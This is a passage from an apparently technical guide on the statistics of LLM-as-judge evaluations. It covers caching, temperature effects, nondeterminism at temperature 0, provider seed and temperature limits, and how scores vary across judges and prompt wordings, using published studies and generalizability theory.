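Caching causes the opposite problem by making repeated scores look more alike than they should. Many services store the answer to a request and return the stored copy when an identical request arrives. Repeating a judge call sends an identical request, so a cache returns the first score instead of running the judge again.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports a study of 350,000 judgments in which nine judges scored each answer three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeated results were byte-identical copies, because the gateway between the study and the models was caching responses. The estimated judge-call variance was therefore zero, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

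An evaluator who didn't notice that the three scores were cached copies of one would report that the judge always gives the same answer the same score. They would also count the copies as separate scores, which makes a pooled standard error too small by a factor of √3. If the cache outlasts the run, rerunning the evaluation on the same answers will reproduce the average exactly, which will look like excellent repeatability, but someone who sends the same requests through another gateway will get new scores.

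Caching is easy to spot when a judge explains its verdicts at a temperature well above 0, since two long explanations will hardly ever match word for word. It is much harder when the judge returns only a number, because a consistent judge would return the same number anyway. Anand caught it by logging the identifier that came with every response. Each new call gets a new identifier, but the cached responses all repeated old ones.

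## What temperature changes and what it leaves

Evaluators often set the temperature to 0 to make repeated outputs agree. In an LLM-judged evaluation, the evaluated model and the judge each have a temperature, and lowering the evaluated model's can change what the evaluation measures.

### The evaluated model at temperature 0

Miller advises against lowering the evaluated model's temperature just to reduce variance, and he gives two small examples to show why. Both use true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token. In the first, the model's chance of being right at T = 1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. At T = 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so it is always right on the questions it got right more than half the time at T = 1 and always wrong on the rest.

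The second example is the same, except that the chances at T = 1 lie between 1/3 and 1. Three-quarters of that range is above one half, so at T = 0 the model gets three-quarters of the questions right.

| | Chances from 0 to 1: T = 1 | T = 0 | Chances from 1/3 to 1: T = 1 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Variance between questions | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/27 | 3/16 |
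| Average variance between answers to one question | 1/6 | 0 | 5/27 | 0 |
| Total variance, one answer per question | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/9 | 3/16 |

In the first example, the lower temperature removes the variance between answers to the same question but triples the variance between questions. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, so 100 questions give a standard error of 5 points either way. At T = 1, the evaluator can reduce the standard error to 3.5 points by sampling four answers per question, or to 2.9 points by sampling a very large number. At T = 0, extra answers are copies of the first, so the standard error stays at 5 points.

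Setting the temperature to 0 makes the score more repeatable for someone who reruns the same 100 questions. With one answer per question at T = 1, the score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. At T = 0, it wouldn't vary at all if the model gave the same answers every time. But the evaluator would learn no more about how the model would do on other questions.

The second example is worse because the expected score also changes, from 66.7% with sampling to 75% at T = 0. With 1,000 questions, the standard error at T = 0 is about 1.4 points. If users get sampled answers, the reported score is 8.3 points too high for them, or about six standard errors. Adding questions shrinks the standard error without reducing that gap.

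Lowering the temperature can make rare behaviour disappear. In the first section's example about cleaning products, an evaluator sampling at T = 0 would never see the dangerous answer that one customer in eleven gets at T = 1.

A result at T = 0 therefore describes the model at T = 0. That is the right setting to test if the company deploys the model that way, as it might for routine tasks such as extracting dates from invoices. If the deployed model samples, the evaluator should sample too.

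### A coding agent at two temperatures

Miller rounds every chance to 0 or 1, which is exact only for single-token answers. In a long answer, greedy decoding may not reach the conclusion that the model would reach most often when sampling. Nobody can predict how far the score will move, or in which direction.

Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 tasks, tested every agent both at its model's recommended temperature and at 0. Here are five of their six agents, with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign:

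| Model | Scaffold | Recommended T | Score at that T | Score at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

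With greedy decoding, DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other. The standard error of the 11-point difference is about 0.45, so chance can't explain it. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. The scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit if greedy decoding got the agent stuck in unproductive loops.

Devstral-2's results hardly changed, but its temperature only went from 0.2 to 0. That is a much smaller change in temperature than DeepSWE-preview's, so the comparison doesn't show that Devstral-2 is less sensitive to temperature.

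The spread between runs did not shrink at temperature 0 for any of the six agents. For Qwen3-32B with nano-agent, which is missing from the table, it went from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Ten runs are too few to show that the spread really grew, but it would have been zero if temperature 0 had made the agents deterministic. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. After that, the agents issued different commands, got different output and tried different solutions.

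### Why outputs still vary at temperature 0

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1000 + 4 to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

A model computes its logits from very long sums, so adding the terms in a different order changes the logits slightly. At temperature 0, this affects the output only if the two most likely tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead of "know", and the rest of each answer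 followed from a different word.

The order of the additions changes partly because servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He explains that the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. That size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can't see, so the differences look random. The server would still return identical answers if it received the same set of requests again.

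He disagrees with a popular explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, that the order depends on which of the chip's parallel threads finishes first. He points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result, and that the calculations a language model normally uses to produce text don't depend on which thread finishes first. If he is right, engineers can fix the problem without giving up parallel computing.

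To measure the variation, he asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

He then replaced the relevant calculations with batch-invariant versions, which add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the server took 42 seconds with the batch-invariant versions and 26 without them. Batch-invariant inference doesn't guarantee the same output on a different chip or with a different software version. Only the people running the server can switch it on.

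Hardware matters because a provider may route two identical requests to different machines. Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature 0 on 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the mathematics test AIME'24 had a standard deviation across configurations of 9.15 points with the common 16-bit number format BF16 and 0 with the more precise 32-bit format FP32.

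Much of the 9-point figure comes from the small size of the test. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points, and the share of heads in 30 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points, even though more than 90% of its answers differed in wording between at least two configurations. There is no obvious reason for rounding to favour right answers over wrong ones, so most of its effects should cancel in a large average, as flips do.

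Yuan and colleagues also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. The standard deviation of the same model's score across six BF16 configurations was 1.7 points with 16 answers to each AIME'24 problem and 0.4 points with 64. Averaging 64 sampled answers gave a much steadier score than using one greedy answer, but took 64 times as much computation.

They recommend either sampling several times and reporting error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) presents a later method that brings greedy outputs at different precisions closer together. It adds less than 4% delay but does not guarantee identical outputs.

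### What providers let evaluators set

Evaluators who use a hosted model can't choose its number format or batch size. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that results will not be fully deterministic even at temperature 0.

Evaluators can't change the temperature on some recent models. According to AWS's developer page *Claude Fable 5*, requests to that June 2026 model through Amazon must set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on its October 2026 successor, Haiku 5.5, because setting a temperature can return an error. The programming tutorial site Real Python reports that Anthropic rejects values other than 1.0 on all models released after Claude Opus 4.6, and that some other reasoning models also reject non-default values.

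Someone repeating an older evaluation may find that the provider has retired the original judge. If that judge ran at temperature 0 and its replacement only runs at temperature 1, the evaluator has to change the judge and the temperature together and can't tell which of them changed the score.

Some providers also accept a seed, the number that starts the random-number generator used for picking tokens. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software makes the same draws, so in principle even T = 1 gives the same text twice. But a seed doesn't control rounding. OpenAI therefore promises only "mostly deterministic" outputs. With each response it returns a fingerprint, which changes when the company changes the underlying system. Microsoft cautions that responses can differ even when the seed and the fingerprint match. In its demonstration, stories about the beginning of the universe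 generated with the same seed, 42, begin with the same several words and then diverge. Cohere, another provider, says that updates to its models may invalidate a seed.

The option to set a seed may also disappear. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reports that the company has marked the setting as deprecated in one of its interfaces and left it out of a newer one.

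Even a seed that worked perfectly would only reproduce the same outputs. If the support assistant happened to do well with seed 42, it would do equally well in every rerun with seed 42, but those reruns wouldn't show how well it does with seed 43. An evaluator who wants four generations per prompt also has to use four different seeds, because reusing one would produce four copies of the same output, as a cache does.

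### The judge at temperature 0

People usually lower the judge's temperature to get the same verdict each time. This doesn't change the answers under evaluation, so Miller's objection applies less directly.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested the effect of temperature on two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each of 29 questions, each judge compared the same two answers 50 times at T = 1 and 10 times at T = 0. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality.

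| Judge | Stray verdicts at T = 1 | Stray verdicts at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's most common verdict on a question, and concludes that about one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun. This underestimates how often a rerun would change the verdict, because either run can produce the less common one. At T = 1, the chance that two single trials disagree could be as high as about 25%. The differing verdicts were also concentrated on some questions. At T = 1, each judge was unanimous on at least 8 of the 29 questions, but on 8 others more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the most common one.

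A small part of the drop at T = 0 comes from using fewer trials. If a judge is equally likely to give either verdict on a question, the less common verdict makes up 44% of 50 trials on average, but only 38% of 10. This difference is too small to explain the fall from 13.3% to 2.8%.

A bigger complication is that Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers from trial to trial, so even a judge with no randomness could change its verdict because the answers had swapped places. Yagubyan suggests that rounding and batching cause the remaining inconsistency at T = 0, but a fixed preference for one position could produce all of it.

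Suppose that GPT-4.1-mini is deterministic at T = 0 and that on some close questions it always picks the answer in the same position. Each of those questions would have about 38% stray verdicts over 10 shuffled trials. GPT-4.1-mini had stray verdicts on 7 of the 29 questions, and its overall rate of 7.9% works out to an average of 33% on those seven, which is well within the range expected from shuffling alone. For GPT-4o-mini, two such questions would account for the whole 2.8%.

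If order explains all the stray verdicts that remained at T = 0, and matters about equally at T = 1, it accounts for roughly a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's stray verdicts at T = 1 and over half of GPT-4.1-mini's. These are upper estimates, since rounding must also contribute. An evaluator could separate the effects of order and rounding by repeating the trials with the order fixed.

Yorke's judge, also at temperature 0, saw every pair in both orders in each run, so shuffling can't explain its flips. Ayyagari's judge flipped verdicts at temperature 0 too. Yorke found far more flips when the judge reasoned first than when it gave only a verdict, and the length of the output probably explains much of that difference. Writing several hundred tokens of reasoning creates many chances for a near-tie between possible next tokens, compared with one when the judge writes only "A" or "B", and any near-tie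 in the reasoning can change the rest of the argument.

### Noisier scores in the same order

A judge's scores can become much noisier without changing a ranking. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate how sycophantic, or flattering to the user, a model's answers were. A model wrote a neutral answer, then rewrote it in three steps toward flattery and three steps away from it. To test the effect of temperature, they had the judge score each of 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. Ten answers came from each extreme and ten were neutral.

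| Judge temperature | Average standard deviation of an answer's five scores | Median | Rank correlation with the true level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

Between temperature 0 and temperature 1, the average standard deviation grew about fifteenfold, but the rank correlation stayed the same. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that the judge preserves the order of the levels even though individual scores vary.

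This ranking was easy to preserve. The most flattering answers addressed users with phrases such as "Dearest Supreme Being", and a judge could be off by a whole point and still tell them from a neutral reply. Bohacek and colleagues also averaged five scores before calculating the correlation, which removed more than half of the noise. Two systems of nearly equal quality, each scored once, could easily swap ranks.

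The medians show that the noise was uneven across answers. At T = 0.5, at least half of them got the same score all five times, so the average of 0.59 comes from the rest, whose scores varied.

### One call at temperature 0 or several sampled calls

A judge at temperature 0 returns its most probable score, whereas the average of many sampled calls approaches its expected score. The two can differ. Suppose a judge that returns only a number has these probabilities for three answers:

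| Answer | Chance of a 7 | Chance of an 8 | Expected score | Score at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | 7.05 | 7 |
| B | 55% | 45% | 7.45 | 7 |
| C | 45% | 55% | 7.55 | 8 |

Temperature 0 hides the difference of 0.4 between A and B and turns the difference of 0.1 between B and C into a full point. These errors may largely cancel over many varied answers, but they won't if the judge's most likely score is the same for almost every answer. If an update to the support assistant raised the chance of an 8 from 10% to 40% on every answer, the expected score would rise by 0.3, but the average at temperature 0 would stay at 7.

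The expected score is useful because it includes the judge's weaker preferences, which are often all that separates two similar systems. It isn't necessarily closer to the score a careful human would give.

For an average over many answers, setting the judge to temperature 0 saves little or no money. One sampled call per answer costs about the same as one greedy call, and the average of the sampled scores is an unbiased estimate of the judge's expected score. Sampling also adds little noise. In the previous worked example with one judge call per generation, removing all of the judge's randomness would only reduce the spread across regenerations from 0.81 points to 0.79.

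Miller describes a way to get the expected score from a single call. If a model gives its answer in one token and the provider reveals the token probabilities, the evaluator can average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. He proposes this for the evaluated model, but the arithmetic is the same for a judge and would give 7.45 for answer B. The method doesn't work if the judge reasons first, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning it wrote in that call.

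The case for temperature 0 is stronger when someone will act on individual verdicts. If a judge answers with a single token, its verdict at T = 0 is the one that a majority vote over unlimited sampled calls would reach, and it needs only one call. In Yagubyan's data at T = 1, a single trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took 3 trials, and reaching 95% took 11. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and 50 weren't enough for 95%.

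A single verdict at temperature 0 doesn't show whether the decision was close. If ten sampled calls split 6 to 4, a safety reviewer knows to look at the answer, but one call at temperature 0 would return the same verdict whether the split was 6 to 4 or 10 to 0. A reviewer with a small budget could use temperature 0 for the first pass and then sample repeatedly for the answers that matter most.

Yagubyan recommends a minimum standard of 10 trials at T = 0, with the answer order shuffled. For a judge that gives only a verdict, that seems a poor use of 10 calls. Two calls at T = 0, one in each order, would show most of what can change at that temperature, and the evaluator would learn more by running the other eight at T = 1.

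## Results under another judge, prompt wording or model version

Suppose a second evaluator scores the support assistant's 400 answers with a different judge. The new judge might agree exactly with the old one, or it might give every answer two points less. The first evaluator's 800 scores would be the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can show how far the new average will be from the old one.

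Each set-up $s$ has its own long-run average score $\mu_s$. The first run's mean estimates $\mu_1$, and more scores make that estimate more precise. But none of those scores depends on $\mu_2$, the average under a second set-up, whether that set-up uses a different judge, a reworded instruction or a new version of the same judge.

### Precision and accuracy

If there is a right score θ, such as the average that a large panel of careful people would give, the expected squared error of the mean is

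$$E\big[(\bar{y}-\theta)^2\big] = (\mu_1-\theta)^2 + SE^2$$

The mean squared error of an average score is the squared bias plus the squared standard error, and only the standard error shrinks as scores accumulate. If a judge scores half a point too high on average on a ten-point scale and the standard error is 0.065, the root-mean-square error is 0.504. Quadrupling the number of scores reduces it to 0.501.

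Evaluators sometimes check a judge by giving it the same input twice, which tests precision but not accuracy. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature 0. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliability above 0.95, yet their verdicts deviated from an even split between the first and second positions by 19 and 13 percentage points. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses twice and no score changed. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, but an inaccurate judge that repeated its scores would have got the same result.

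### Twelve judges on the same essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much the choice of judge can matter. The study was pre-registered, meaning that Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the main data. Twelve models each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Here are four of them:

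| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart (95% interval 212 to 226). All twelve correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, so an evaluator who chose a judge by its correlation would not have noticed the difference in severity. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and Sunkavalli treats them as a reference point rather than the truth. The 219-point gap doesn't depend on the human scores, because it is a difference between two judges.

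Two trained human raters differed much less on a set of English essays. Their averages were about 1% of the score range apart, while the averages of eleven LLM judges spanned 15% to 33% of the range. Comparing the most extreme judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation among the judges was still 8 to 15 times that between the two raters.

Updating the judge model also changed the scores. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points, and replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. Replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 changed it by only 19 points. A school that upgraded its judge between two years could therefore report a large decline in writing quality when there was none. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so changes in the hosting may explain part of these differences.

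Repeat scoring made the judges consistent but not accurate. Nine of the twelve judges reached the conventional self-consistency threshold of 0.80 with one call per essay, and the other three needed two. Sonnet 4.6 still had a typical error of 243 points after averaging three calls. Its severity alone accounts for 60% of the squared error (189² of 243²). If its calls varied as much as the average judge's, averaging an unlimited number of them would reduce the error only to about 242 points.

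Correcting the bias requires information from outside the judge. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate each judge's average offset. Subtracting that offset reduced the average error across the panel from 191 points to 160. The remaining error was mostly disagreement about particular essays, which a constant correction can't remove.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests, treats judges as a source of variance, just like prompts and generations. To estimate how much variance comes from each source, the evaluator needs at least two judges to score the same items. The evaluator can then project the error of any other design by dividing each variance by the number of times that design samples its source.

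Sunkavalli's essays give these variances:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Essays and exam questions | 14,552 |
| Judges | 4,048 |
| Judge-by-essay interaction | 3,471 |
| Judge-by-question interaction | 245 |
| Repeat calls | 1,877 |

A judge-by-essay interaction is the part of a judge's difference from the other judges on an essay that the judge's general severity doesn't explain. If a judge usually scores 50 points below the others but scores one essay 120 points below them, the interaction for that essay is the extra 70 points.

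Suppose an evaluator wants the average score of a fixed set of n essays and regards the judges as a sample from a larger supply. With J judges and R calls per essay, and leaving out the small judge-by-question term, the variance due to judging is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{judge}\times\text{essay}}^2}{Jn} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{call}}^2}{JnR}$$

For one judge, one call per essay and 977 essays, this variance is 4,048 + 3.6 + 1.9, which gives a standard deviation of 64 points. Using ten times as many essays or ten calls per essay would leave the standard deviation at 64, while using four judges would halve it to 32. The ordinary standard error from a single judge's 977 scores would be about 4.5 points.

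### A ceiling on what one judge can resolve

Comparing two systems under the same judge removes the effect of the judge's general severity, which lowers both averages equally, but not the effect of a judge's preference for one of the systems. If a judge scores long answers higher and system A writes long answers, A gains on every item. Anand studied how this system-by-judge interaction affects benchmarks.

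With n items, J judges and R calls per answer, the error variance of a system's average, relative to other systems on the same items and judges, is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2}{Jn} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{JnR}$$

The subscripts s, i and j stand for system, item and judge, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between repeat calls. The number of items divides every term except the system-by-judge term. The generalizability coefficient compares this error with the real variance between systems, $\sigma_s^2$:

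$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

It is 1 when the differences between averages are all real and 0 when they are all error. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, it can rise no higher than

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

Anand estimated these variances by having nine judges score 42 systems from 0 to 5. The systems were 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. On MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.600, well below the conventional threshold of 0.8. Putting Anand's variances into the formula, with one call per answer, shows what items and judges each contribute:

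| Judges | 30 items | 300 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Anand advises evaluators to spend money on judges before items. That is right for someone with one judge and 300 items, but with only 30 items, even an unlimited number of judges would reach only 0.82. An evaluator with five judges and 30 items would gain more from increasing the items to 300 than from increasing the judges to 25.

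The ceiling also depends on which judges are included. Three of the nine were a deliberately weak model, an older model and a duplicate of another judge served by a different provider. With only the six models current in 2026, the MT-Bench ceiling rose to 0.798, and the ceilings on three other sets of items were between 0.829 and 0.929. A single current judge therefore met the usual standard on three of the four sets. The duplicate's disagreement with the original was at most 5% of the disagreement between different current models, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of provider.

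Pairwise comparison almost removed the ceiling. Anand had four judges compare each of 12 systems with GPT-4o mini on 24 items, in both orders, and the ceiling was 0.986. With only 11 systems in the final analysis, the 95% interval is 0.934 to 1.000, but even its lower end is above every ceiling Anand measured for 0-to-5 scoring. Judges apparently agree much more on which answer is better than on what score it deserves. Anand's judges also shared a bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Showing every pair in both orders balances out this bias, which adding more items in a single order would not do.

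A high coefficient doesn't mean the judges are right. On a summarisation test with expert ratings, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

### Larger samples and worse intervals

Messing applied generalizability theory to whole evaluation pipelines and tested how often ordinary 95% confidence intervals contain the right answer. Three judges scored 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of model answers. Each judge scored every match under five wordings of the instructions, and Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording as the right answer. Intervals from a single combination did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the overall average only 78% of the time. The extra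 matches narrowed each interval around the average for its own combination, much as extra scores do when there is a run effect.

In two other applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for variation across judges and prompt wordings.

In the safety application, on AILuminate, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the judge-by-item interaction for another 16.7%. Messing used only three judges, very few for estimating a variance, but the judge-related share of the total variance stayed between 68% and 83% when he left out each judge in turn.

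Repeat calls and temperature, however, contributed almost nothing to the variance of the mean. Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings, with one call each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the usual design. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost. Temperature also had little effect on the average scores for Sunkavalli's essays, where raising it from 0 to 0.7 moved no judge's average by more than 9 points in 1,000. An evaluator who wants a mean that holds up under another judge or wording can therefore mostly skip repeat calls, even though individual verdicts may change from call to call.

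*MÖVE* compares the spread within one judge to the spread between judges. When one judge scored the same output repeatedly, the standard deviation was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three judges (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3), it averaged 0.100 to 0.221, or two to four times as much.

Averaging shrinks random variation but not a consistent difference between judges, so the gap between the two is much wider for means than for individual scores. When judging 200 outputs for faithfulness to a source text, Mistral Large 3 gave an average of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. Random variation between calls would move either average by only about 0.003. Individual cases suggest that GPT-4o mini scored low because it marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the point explicitly, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. The judges also ranked the outputs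 differently, so subtracting a constant from each judge's scores would not have made the scores agree.

### Changing the wording and keeping the judge

In Messing's safety data, the wording of the judge's instructions contributed less than 0.5% of the variance through effects that all the judges shared. Effects of wording that differed from judge to judge (the interaction between wording and judge) contributed 12.4%, and an evaluator who uses a single judge is exposed to both.

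Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found that rewording a judge's instructions could change a result by much more than its standard error. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at temperature 0, judged whether six models' answers to 400 requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench were harmful. Zhang wrote 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Depending on the version, it judged from 13.3% to 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful. The ordinary standard error of either figure is at most 2.4 percentage points.

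Much of that range came from changes that most evaluators would consider trivial. Two of the versions asked for the same step-by-step assessment, with small differences in phrasing. For example, one described the judge as an expert in AI safety assessment and the other as a seasoned content safety specialist. DeepSeek V3's rate was 13.3% under one and 33.3% under the other.

The effect was very uneven. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points across all 12 versions. The rate for requests involving copyright moved by 39.6 points, probably because it is unclear whether paraphrasing a protected text counts as harmful. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which wording is most accurate.

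Yorke compared rewording the judge's instructions with rerunning them unchanged, using GPT-4.1 as the judge on the same 500 Arena-Hard prompts. One version told the judge that the task was coding assistance, one put accuracy first, and one asked for a verdict with no reasoning. The last column shows how many more outcomes changed than expected from the two set-ups' own reruns.

| Instructions | Score, first run | Score, second run | Outcomes that differ from the default | Excess over reruns |
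|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 52.82 | 54.02 | – | – |
| Coding description | 53.23 | 54.51 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | 53.27 | 52.64 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Verdict only | 49.30 | 49.42 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

The two verdict-only runs differed by 0.12 points, so the score was very repeatable under those instructions. But it was 4.09 points below the score under the default instructions, which put GPT-4.1 mini ahead of o3-mini instead of just behind. Most of the changed outcomes became ties. The verdict-only version also dropped several other instructions, such as the one to write a reference answer first, so Yorke doesn't attribute the whole difference to the missing reasoning.

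Putting accuracy first changed the average by only half a point, which could be chance, although it changed more outcomes than a rerun did. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge in May 2026, the average changed by only 0.18 points, but the outcome changed on 38.3% of prompts. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead lowered the average by 3.97 points. Settings also differed between providers, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the model.

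The wording of the evaluated model's own prompt also affects its scores. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) treats all wordings with the same meaning as a population to sample from. It calls an evaluation reliable if, with a probability of at least 90%, the mean and variance of the scores over the sampled wordings are each within 0.01 of their values over all wordings. The number of wordings needed depends on the model and the benchmark. *MÖVE* tested 15 models on summarising legal texts under three prompts. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 across the prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. A change of 0.034 is enough to reorder models in the middle of the ranking but not to confuse the best with the worst.

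### Tasks where the set-up matters less

These large effects come mostly from tasks that leave the judge room for interpretation. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent reasoning models on a task that leaves much less. The judges had to decide whether 600 answers to difficult questions were correct, with the right answers in front of them. Varying the model, the detail of the instructions and the amount of reasoning gave 60 set-ups. All 60 agreed on 429 of the answers, and the average accuracy was 96.5%. (The judges' own votes settled most of the labels, which flatters that figure somewhat.)

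The same judges also rated sentences on a seven-point scale. Their averages typically differed from human ratings by 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, on which people agreed less with each other. A few set-ups did much worse, and changing only the rating scale could shift the average by up to 0.93 points.

Even on the correctness task, the judges made different kinds of mistakes. The share of a judge's errors in which it passed a wrong answer varied by up to 56.1 percentage points between models. This hardly affects an average when errors are rare, but it would matter to a company that uses the judge to keep wrong answers from its customers.

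### If the judge is part of the definition

An evaluator might object that other judges are irrelevant. If the reported measure is "the average score from this version of GPT-4.1 under these instructions", a different judge measures something else, so a different score from it is not an error. On this view, the ordinary standard error already includes everything it should.

The objection is correct for that measure, and Messing notes that intervals which allow for new judges are too wide for a fixed panel. In the Chatbot Arena test, the target that the ordinary interval missed was an average over judges and wordings, not the average for the interval's own combination of judge and wording. *MÖVE* keeps GPT-4o mini as its single, documented judge, partly for cost, and argues that the judge's strictness may suit public administration. A company that wants to know whether this month's assistant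 scores higher than last month's can also reasonably keep one judge, as long as the judge doesn't favour a style that changed between the two.

But the narrower definition limits what the evaluator can conclude. "GPT-4.1 gives this assistant a higher score" is a fact about GPT-4.1 as well as about the assistant. Readers usually want to know whether the assistant is more helpful or less dangerous, which is a claim about the assistant alone. If another reasonable judge would reverse the result, that claim is in doubt even though the measurement was precise. The definition also has to include the exact prompt wording, since Zhang's results show that a rate can vary by more than 20 points even when the judge and the definition of harm stay the same.

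Allowing for other judges also requires defining which judges count. Anand's ceiling for MT-Bench changed from 0.600 to 0.798 depending on which were included, and calculation can't determine whether an outdated or deliberately weak model should be among them. Adding judges doesn't guarantee accuracy, because they may share a bias, as Anand's judges did towards the first answer.

A measurement that depends on one commercial model cannot be repeated once that model is unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. Anyone who continues such a study with another judge needs to know how much the scores depend on the choice of judge.

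## Whether differences and rankings survive a second run

Most evaluations end in a comparison, such as the new version of the support assistant scoring higher than the old one, or a model coming third out of ten. A stricter judge can lower every score without changing these conclusions. But if two systems are only 0.2 points apart, a shift too small to matter for either score alone can reverse their order. The relevant standard error for a comparison is therefore that of the difference between the two scores.

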